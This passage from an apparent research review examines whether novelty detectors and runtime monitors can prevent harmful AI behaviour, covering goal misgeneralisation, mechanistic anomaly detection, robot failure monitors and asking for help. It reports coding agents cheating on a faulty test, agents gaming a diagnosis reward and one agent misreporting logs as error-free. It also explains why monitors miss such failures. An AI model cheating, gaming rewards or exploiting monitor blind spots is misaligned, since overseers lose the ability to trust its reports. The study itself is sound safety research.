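Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, without advice on how to respond, to separate noticing it from coping with it. On Endless Terminals, this recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance (59.2% to 82.1% across models). Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. The rest may reflect poor adaptation, or some altered tasks may be harder.

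They also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the undisclosed runs. An agent "recognised" a change if it explicitly treated the evidence as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a fix, and "revised" its strategy if it got past the obstacle with a new method.

| Share of runs reaching each stage (%) | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
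| Grok-4.20 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 47.1 |

Grok-4.20 recognised the change as often as GPT-5.5 did, but in about a quarter of all its runs it got no further than recognising it. In 41% of its runs, it at least once repeated what had just failed, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. Running without extended reasoning may have hurt Grok-4.20, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and adapted well.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, nearly always diagnosed a change once it had recognised one, so most of its failures came from the fifth of runs in which it never treated anything as unexpected. One exception was in a task where the altered log files used a different text encoding, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, but it repeated similar searches and then reported that the logs contained no errors.

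Diagnosis was correlated with success in every model. When GPT-5.5 revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 96% of the time, compared with 68% when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix. Even so, the results suggest that a diagnosis tied to the next action is more useful than SAIL-ON's second lesson might imply.

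### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning and tested it on Endless Terminals tasks that it had not seen.

| Training | Original tasks solved (%) | Altered tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7 | 26.3 |
| Original and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 |
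| The same, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 |

Ordinary training made the model much better at original tasks but only slightly better at altered ones, so the gap between them grew from 29 to 46 points. Including altered tasks in training reduced the gap to 30. Having the agent label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising reduced it to 26. The model trained to predict the terminal's output did nearly as well on altered tasks as the one trained on them, although its own training included none. Learning to predict a command's output may help a model detect when the output is unexpected.

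The improvement on altered tasks may not extend to other kinds of changes. The same pipeline produced the training and test changes, so the model may partly have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like. On TB-Lite, a separate and harder collection, training on altered tasks as well raised success on the altered versions only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

One reward scheme made an agent appear to diagnose its failures more often but succeed less. It gave extra credit for new fixes that the agent tried after a failure and labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures followed by an action with one of those labels rose from 32% to 88%, but success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%.

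### Overlooked hints and outdated rules

Agents can also ignore a change that would help them, even when they see it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three older language-model agents. On Terminal-Bench, the agents came across the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, in over 90% of runs the agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they called it in fewer than 7%.

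When an agent leaves such a file alone, inattention seems a more likely reason than reluctance to cheat. One model used the planted solutions in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs when it had a larger reasoning budget, up from 11% with a smaller one. On another benchmark, agents that also had a file-editing tool used the planted solutions less. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a dedicated tool start using it right away instead of first examining their surroundings.

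Newer models also struggle when a rule changes without warning. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses among four levels of intervention in invented cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determines the best choice, and the agent can test as many made-up cases as it likes to work out the rule. Partway through, a new factor replaces one of those in the rule, and another factor reverses its effect. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62.

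Six of the eight models had learned to do clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after it, and by the end each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change. Some of these agents may never have identified the factor that changed, so they had nothing in their descriptions to update.

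Forcing the agents to run more tests raised the average number of distinct tests from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. What the agents tested seemed to matter more. Among the models that recognised changes reasonably often, agents tended to identify the change in episodes where they repeated earlier tests more often. Repeating a test shows directly whether the same case now has a different answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated about ten tests per episode, while GPT-6 Luna, which gave identical descriptions in 66% of its episodes, repeated fewer than one.

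## Whether dangerous behaviour comes with unfamiliar inputs

The safety case for novelty detectors depends partly on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, which detection scores measure. It also depends on the claim that trained systems behave dangerously mainly on inputs unlike those they learned from, which detection scores don't support.

### The safety argument

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that learned to clean factory floors. In an office, it might do damage with the harsh cleaning materials that worked in the factory, or try to wash a pet with soap because it had never seen a pet. A person in an unfamiliar job can recognise that old habits may not apply, but a trained system may remain just as confident, as speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did when some of the researchers gave them noisy ones. Safety checks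 that rely on trained components have the same weakness. If a vision system decides whether the robot's path is clear, an unfamiliar scene may make the check fail without any sign of trouble.

Amodei and colleagues describe the problem using two distributions, p₀ for the training data and p* for the data the system encounters in use. They want the system to perform well on p* much of the time, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

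In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) compare future AI systems with nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where careful organisations run hazardous systems and mostly avoid catastrophes. In such an organisation, a detector would warn the operators about unfamiliar inputs and could switch the system to a fail-safe policy. Designers can't list every rare case in advance. For example, a self-driving car may meet a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect detectors to help against deliberate misuse, because familiar kinds of misuse are easier to block, so attackers have a reason to try new ones. But attackers can also choose inputs that look familiar.

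This argument is attractive because developers don't have to predict how the system will fail. They test it where they can and treat everything else as suspect. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems and argues that methods for addressing one can help with the other.

What Amodei and colleagues ask for is a warning of bad performance, and flagging unfamiliar inputs is only one way to get it. It works to the extent that three premises hold:

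1. Harmful behaviour occurs mainly on unfamiliar inputs.
2. "Unlike the training data" has a definite meaning for the system in question.
3. The novelty shows in whatever the detector examines.

The alarm must also come in time and lead to something safer, which is a separate problem.

A detector can prevent at most the share of harmful acts that it flags:

P(flag | harm) = P(novel | harm) · P(flag | novel, harm) + P(familiar | harm) · P(flag | familiar, harm)

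Suppose 60% of harmful acts follow novel inputs, and a detector flags 80% of those inputs and 5% of the familiar inputs that lead to harm. It then flags the inputs that lead to 50% of harmful acts (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05). Flagging every novel input would raise this to only 62%. Benchmarks measure how often a detector flags novel inputs in general. They don't measure what share of harmful acts follow novel inputs, and the novel inputs that lead to harm may be harder to flag than the average one.

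A designer also cannot assume that stranger inputs are more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a difference between distributions does not by itself prove failure, and that there is no general rule that a larger difference means a larger risk of catastrophe.

### Running past the coin

The best support for the first premise comes from agents that stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from incompetence. An agent that loses its skills in a new environment can cause accidents, but one that keeps them while pursuing an unintended goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states.

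Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. A program generated a great variety of training levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

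"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so nothing in the training favoured the intended goal. The agent's learning method, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues checked both:

- Over 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.
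- When they made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times that it got there, although the critic valued the spot in front of the wall most.

The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

Goal misgeneralisation fits the first premise by definition, since it occurs only when conditions differ from those in training, but the difference can be slight. In another of their experiments, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes contained the same kinds of objects and differed only in having twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

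Prevention can require little change to training when the designers know what to vary. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that relies less on the designers' foresight. It trains the agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible result in any environment, which discourages it from neglecting rare levels where the two goals conflict. In grid worlds, existing training methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary random variation, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The range of environments must still include some where the goals conflict.

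Developers would also benefit from predicting the goal before deployment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this prediction problem using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Would a detector have fired?

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this directly. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the random levels. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, the expert chose the next move.

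Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next move, measured by scores such as the highest probability, the highest logit and the entropy. Two more applied Deep SVDD, one to the raw image and the other to the agent's own features. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point, then scores new ones by their distance from it. Trinh and colleagues set all the thresholds from scores on familiar levels.

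Every detector helped the agent reach more coins than it did alone. But a control that asked for help just as often, at random moments, clearly beat the uncertainty scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. The uncertainty scores rarely triggered a request when the agent came to the misplaced coin, and most of their requests came at the far wall, after the agent had run past the coin. The better of the two Deep SVDD detectors spread its requests over the whole level, and Trinh and colleagues found no connection between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

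To find out what a better detector could achieve, they trained two policies for requesting help on the random levels, which real operators could not do. The policy that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

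Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the features could represent the coin without the policy using that information, but the conclusion is consistent with the critic's lack of response to the coin. It also fits Li and colleagues' argument that training gives a classifier no reason to represent differences that don't help with its task. The raw-image detector had access to the novelty in the pixels but barely beat the uncertainty scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so little of the picture. A detector must therefore have access to the novelty and also give a small yellow object more weight than a new background.

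### Failure on ordinary inputs

Other failures occur on ordinary inputs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and four versions of each question.

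These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions on which at least one of five models had made a mistake in four tries. The questions were also newly written, so a strict definition would count all of them as unfamiliar. But when a model answers the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, any score computed from the input alone is the same both times. Such a score can at most mark the question as risky, and can't separate the good run from the bad one.

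Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question may not help either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems in five rounds. Adding a red herring to the problems lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.436 in the versions that didn't ask for an explanation. The models' answers stayed about as consistent between rounds, scoring 0.860 without the red herring and 0.867 with it, on a scale where 1 means the same answer every time. A detector that relied on disagreement between repeated answers would have missed the drop in accuracy.

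Mistakes about mugs and economics are not dangerous in themselves, but agents also break rules in ordinary-looking conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which only code written to fool it could pass. The instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. In 17 experiments, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

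| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |

These figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open-weight models, though its size varied. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points, to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's by 41 points, to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

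A record that contains accepted cheats may be unusual compared with the models' training data, and a detector might flag it. However, some of the triggers were much more ordinary. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The record was empty in both cases. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates submit honest code and fail, while none of those with an empty record did. To prevent such cases, a novelty detector would have to flag a plain statement of how grading works or a teammate's failed test.

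It was also hard to tell from the general form of the conditions whether agents would cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, the share that cheated on the first problem rose to 30%. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

The first premise therefore holds for only some serious failures. None of these experiments shows what share of harmful acts follows novel inputs, and a detector's estimated value depends on that share.

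### What "unlike the training data" means for a model trained on the web

For the network trained on cats and dogs, it is fairly clear what the training data were and why an airplane differs from them. The second premise is harder to apply to a language model trained first on much of the web and then with rewards for completing tasks.

Almost every long text is new to such a model. If about ten different tokens could plausibly come next at each point in a text, there are 10^50 plausible passages of 50 tokens, and a training set of 20 trillion tokens contains at most 2 × 10^13 of them. A detector that flagged every passage missing from the training set would flag nearly everything. But almost every word and short phrase occurs in the training set many times, so a detector that looked for unfamiliar words and short phrases would flag almost nothing. Any useful detector has to judge novelty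 at some level between these two, and the data do not determine which level.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so surprisal can be computed for any text, but it doesn't reliably indicate danger. A string of random letters has very high surprisal and is usually harmless, while a plainly worded instruction to delete a folder has low surprisal whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only backup.

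Distributions can also differ without any input being unfamiliar. If medical questions made up 1% of a model's training data and make up 90% of its work in a hospital, the distributions are very different, yet each question may closely resemble many in the training data. The mazes with extra keys are a small example of this. As with gradual drift, a detector has no particular input to reject.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour helps to produce its own training data, so every update to its policy shifts the training distribution, as Langosco and colleagues note. There is then no single p₀, and designers have to decide whether early situations that the agent no longer meets still count as familiar. They also have to decide which stage of training to measure familiarity against. A coding agent may have read thousands of web pages about erasing disks without ever having received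 a reward or penalty for deciding whether to erase one. The situation is familiar from the agent's reading but new to its reinforcement learning, which did more to shape how it acts.

In an interactive system, the circumstances can change while the text stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists permissions, feedback and the behaviour of other actors among the things that can differ after deployment, and adds that an agent's own actions can change the situations it meets. For example, an instruction to tidy up a database reads the same whether the agent has access to a test copy or to the real one.

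Unfamiliar inputs still matter for broadly trained models. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that models trained on internet data and huge amounts of driving data still failed in rare road situations. But when training is this broad, somebody has to choose what to compare an input with. One sensible choice is to call an input unfamiliar if it is unlike the situations in which developers have checked the system's behaviour, because those checks, rather than the training itself, are the reason to trust the system.

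This makes the second premise definite, but it requires a decision about how to measure likeness. Boult and colleagues' framework for SAIL-ON left both the measure and its threshold to be chosen for each task. A measure that gives little weight to the coin's position will count CoinRun levels with the coin placed at random as familiar, and the designers who trained the agent with the coin always at the end had not thought its position mattered.

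### Looking for anomalies inside the model

The third premise fails when the inputs and outputs both look normal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way. The predicted pictures are identical, but the model presumably computes them in different ways.

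Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect that difference. Researchers collect a trusted set of cases in which the model behaves well, characterise how its internal computation produces the answers, then check whether the same computation accounts for the answer to a new input. They don't need to understand the computation fully. ARC hopes to find a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour and test whether it still applies. In a later overview of its research, ARC lists the method as an optional ingredient for judging whether outputs look good "for the right reasons."

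Experiments have so far used simpler statistics. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer differently depending on the name in the prompt. The models were to answer correctly if the name came from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it came from another, which included Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with four names from Alice's group. They then had to tell the two groups apart on hard questions with other names from both.

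Johnston and colleagues tested detectors that used many combinations of internal measurements and scores. Some applied the Mahalanobis distance to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Others used attribution, which estimates how much each internal component affects the final answer. The table shows the average AUROC over all detectors, with the best detector's AUROC in brackets.

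| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Multiplication | 0.886 (1.000) | 0.921 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

The best detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked well across all models and tasks. The populations task is an awkward test because the correct answer was nearly always "true" for the easy questions and nearly always "false" for the hard ones. The detectors' poor results on the sentiment task are more troubling because Llama had clearly learned to behave in two ways. Picking the best detector for each task also requires labelled anomalies, which an operator would not have.

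It is uncertain whether the successful detectors responded to the faulty reasoning. They did about as well on questions where the rule of thumb happened to give the correct answer. A detector of unusual reasoning should do this, but so would one that merely noticed the type of name. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version of the test that used only two names, which suggests that the names had revealed the answer.

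EleutherAI's earlier *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that methods based on attribution, the more mechanistic of the two measurements, did not consistently beat methods that used only activations. Judging whole batches of inputs worked better than judging them one at a time. In the 2025 experiments, scores from different activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated, and detection was generally good where Alice-like and Bob-like prompts produced well-separated activations. In practice, these detectors therefore measure distance in feature space and share the weaknesses of other detectors that do. Results were worse on Llama than on Mistral, and EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging.

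*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a measure closer to the original idea. It uses influence functions, which estimate how far the model's outputs on two examples depend on the same parameters. If an answer depends on parameters that matter little for any trusted example, the method treats the answer as the product of an unusual mechanism. The defender needs the model's parameters and a set of trusted examples but no knowledge of the training data, and so doesn't have to define what counts as unlike that data.

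A model's internal state can also reveal something about rule-breaking. Vaid trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that it may cheat, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. The probe worked because Vaid knew what to look for. An anomaly detector might flag nothing, because acting on apparent permission is normal for such models.

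The same difficulty applies to goal misgeneralisation. If the CoinRun agent learned to go right, it uses the same internal mechanism whether the coin is at the end of the level or in the middle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar example of a model trained to judge whether code is correct. The model may learn to predict the truth or to predict what a human engineer would say, and if all the training labels are correct, both policies earn the same reward. They differ only on code that would fool the engineer. A model that predicts the engineer's verdict approves that code by the same mechanism it has always used, so a search for unusual mechanisms would not flag the approval.

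## What has to happen after an alarm

Even a detector that flags most dangerous inputs prevents harm only if its alarms are rare enough for people to take them seriously, the alarms come in time, and the response is safer than what the system was about to do.

### Rare novelty and false alarms

Suppose one step in 10,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95% of novel steps and 5% of familiar ones. In a million steps, it flags 95 of the 100 novel steps and 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones, or about 526 false alarms for each true one. On a benchmark with equal numbers of novel and familiar inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In the million-step example, catching every novel step would still leave about 500 false alarms for each true one. For false alarms to be no more common than true ones, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

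If a change lasts, the detector can wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm. The table assumes the same error rates, a lasting change every 10,000 steps on average, and errors that are independent from step to step.

| Flags in a row required | Steps between false alarms | False alarms per change | Steps to detect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 420 | 24 | 2.2 |
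| 3 | 8,420 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 0.06 | 4.6 |

If errors are independent, each extra flag required before an alarm makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays detection by only a little over one step. Real errors are rarely independent. A robot facing an oddly lit wall may produce false flags for as long as it looks at the wall. If each false flag has a 90% chance of leading to another, 73% of such runs reach four flags, so waiting for four flags prevents only about a quarter of these false alarms. Waiting also misses any novelty that lasts just a step or two.

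### When a delay matters

A Monopoly agent that takes five games to detect a new rule loses at most those five games, and it can still win most of the next 75. The pole-balancing agent in SAIL-ON could also tolerate delays of four to nine episodes, because every episode began with the pole upright again.

An agent cannot undo some actions, such as deleting a company's only backup. If each action after a change has a 10% chance of doing irreversible harm, and the alarm comes after four actions, the harm has already happened in 34% of cases. If the first action is certain to do the harm, a detector that compares predictions with outcomes cannot prevent it, because it must see the outcome first. Preventing it requires an alarm based on the situation or the planned action.

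### Monitors for robots

Many robots learn tasks by imitating successful demonstrations, so a run that is going wrong tends to look unlike their training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which uses this difference to detect failures after learning only from successful runs. Its best score for unfamiliarity comes from a network that converts familiar observations into noise that follows a bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to land farther from the centre. FAIL-Detect then uses conformal prediction on further successful runs to set a separate threshold for each moment of the task, because some stages vary more than others. This limits the share of successful runs that it flags, provided that new runs resemble the earlier ones.

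Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect caught failures more accurately and sooner than earlier methods, in simulation and on real robots. Their tests also show that novelty doesn't always lead to failure. A robot that had learned to fold a towel faced a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, neither of which was in its training data. It usually failed but sometimes succeeded, and an alarm about the unfamiliar scene would have interrupted the successful runs.

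FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), tries to separate the two by raising an alarm only when several observations look unfamiliar and the robot's choice of action is uncertain. The paper reports earlier and more accurate predictions than existing methods. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two scores, one of which detects failures early but less accurately than the other.

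An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured that time for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at top speed. Whenever the object slid off, they replayed the run with an emergency stop at different moments until they found the latest stop that would have kept the object on the tray. They trained their detector, PREFAIL, to predict that moment from the robot's movements and the motion of the object relative to the tray. They counted an alarm after that moment as a false positive, even though the failure was real.

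| | Precision (share of alarms that were right and in time) | Recall (share of failures caught) | Share of the available time that passed before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREFAIL, simulation | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| PREFAIL, real robot | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.93 |
| FAIL-Detect versions, simulation | 0.37–0.39 | 1.000 | 0.08–0.27 |
| FAIL-Detect versions, real robot | 0.48–0.51 | 1.000 | 0.20–0.30 |

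FAIL-Detect caught every failure in this test because it flagged every run. It is probably poorly suited to a fast-moving tray, and PREFAIL had the advantage of training on labelled failures of the same kind.

PREFAIL's precision depends on how often the robot fails. About half of the real runs in the test ended in failure, and judging from the figures, roughly 6% of the successful ones set off an alarm. If only one run in 100 failed, about one alarm in seven would be correct.

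### Stopping

Stopping after an alarm doesn't always leave a system safe. If a robot arm stops too late, inertia still carries the object off the tray. A car that halts in fast traffic may cause the accident that stopping was meant to prevent.

Unnecessary stops also have a cost, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, compared with the benefit of stopping runs that would fail. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, S the average saving from stopping such a run early, and C the extra cost of restarting a run that would have succeeded. In simplified form, stopping pays only if the false alarm rate stays below

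f* = p/(1 − p) · d · S/C

In one test, a simulated robot arm failed in 66 of 481 runs, so p/(1 − p) is 0.16. If S is a fifth of C, even a detector that recognises every failure immediately must keep its false alarm rate below 3.2% to beat a policy of never stopping. Across the main tests, this limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%. The real monitors did better on ordinary measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of them beat never stopping.

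The limits are so low partly because every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. If a failure would break something, S could be much larger. If S were twice C, the limit would be about 32%.

### Falling back on a simple action

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lowers and releases anything it is holding, pulls back and tries again. They saved the simulator's state at many points in each run and restarted it many times from each one, with and without the script. Only 14 of the 66 failed runs contained a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success by carrying on. With the script as a second option, the number rose to 34. But under other test conditions the script reduced the chance of recovery, so a fixed fallback can turn a false alarm into a real failure.

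A milder fallback does less damage when the alarm is false. Shangguan and colleagues made their arm slow down in proportion to the predicted risk. One run that should have taken 1.2 seconds originally failed after 0.86 seconds. With the slowdown, it succeeded in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

The right fallback may depend on what has gone wrong. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with one model trained on videos of successful gauge readings and another trained on videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. If neither model recognises a new video, the system reports an anomaly. A known failure can trigger a specific correction, but the robot still has none for an anomaly. The system distinguished successes, known failures and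 anomalies with over 90% accuracy, and did so earlier than a human observer. Ho and colleagues also ran it live on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot.

### Restoring a machine after a cyberattack

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) gave an agent that defends a simulated computer network both a monitor that raises alarms and a fallback for responding to them. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two attackers. One attacker heads straight for the most important server, while the other takes over each part of the network in turn. The monitor flags a step if its combination of previous state, defensive action and new state never occurred in the recordings. The agent then restores the affected machine to an earlier state that it assumes is safe.

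Against the attackers it had trained on, the monitor flagged at least one step in 1 of 1,000 episodes for the direct attacker and in 15 of 1,000 for the other. When Samaddar and colleagues also flagged transitions with a recorded probability below 0.00001, those numbers rose to 782 and 1,000. Rarity alone was a poor reason for an alarm because many ordinary events are individually rare. Less training data also led to more flagged episodes. *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense* (Koutsoukos, 2025) reports 13 and 128 for a monitor trained on only 1,000 episodes.

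When the attacker switched from the gradual strategy to the direct one, the alarm came one step later. If the agent restored the machine and then switched to its defence against the direct attacker, each episode had at most two flagged steps. If the agent switched defences without restoring the machine, the network kept moving into unfamiliar states. If the agent had no defence against the new strategy, flagged steps remained common.

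Samaddar and colleagues conclude that the method can assure safety, but a count of unfamiliar steps doesn't measure the damage an attacker does. Restoring a machine makes the network look familiar again but may also bring back the weakness that let the attacker in. Outside the simulator, a monitor may also treat the real network itself as a novelty. On a more realistic test network, Koutsoukos found that even analysing a user's computer could lead to a state missing from the simulated training data.

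### When asking for help can avoid catastrophe

Asking a person works only if the person can answer in time and knows what to do. Nobody could have answered in the 0.86 seconds before the robot arm dropped its load, and a supervisor who gets 526 false alarms for each true one may stop reading the alarms.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, leave these practical problems aside and ask what help could achieve in principle. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. If each action is 99.9% safe, that chance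 falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, the agent's regret is

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, and for the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to do the same. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

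The central assumption, local generalisation, is that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The assumption is that doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. This assumption fails for an instruction to tidy up a database if the agent's input is the same for a test copy and the real database.

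Local generalisation alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would always have avoided it.

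Plaut and colleagues therefore also limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must have a finite VC dimension, with inputs that are not too concentrated in a few places, or meet a stricter limit that allows any sequence of inputs. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and lets one of them, chosen according to the weights, propose an action. It also asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers.
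2. It finds the most similar recorded input for which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If even that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The first step keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the loss from each one to at most L times the allowed distance. With n-dimensional inputs, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor.

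Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions permanently rule out others. They prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. But the upper bound on the share of steps where the agent asks shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million steps is 3% with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with 100. Starting the agent with a set of recorded examples could improve this considerably.

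The authors also acknowledge that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. The theorem gives a reason to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but assumes that the agent can already recognise them. Its guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

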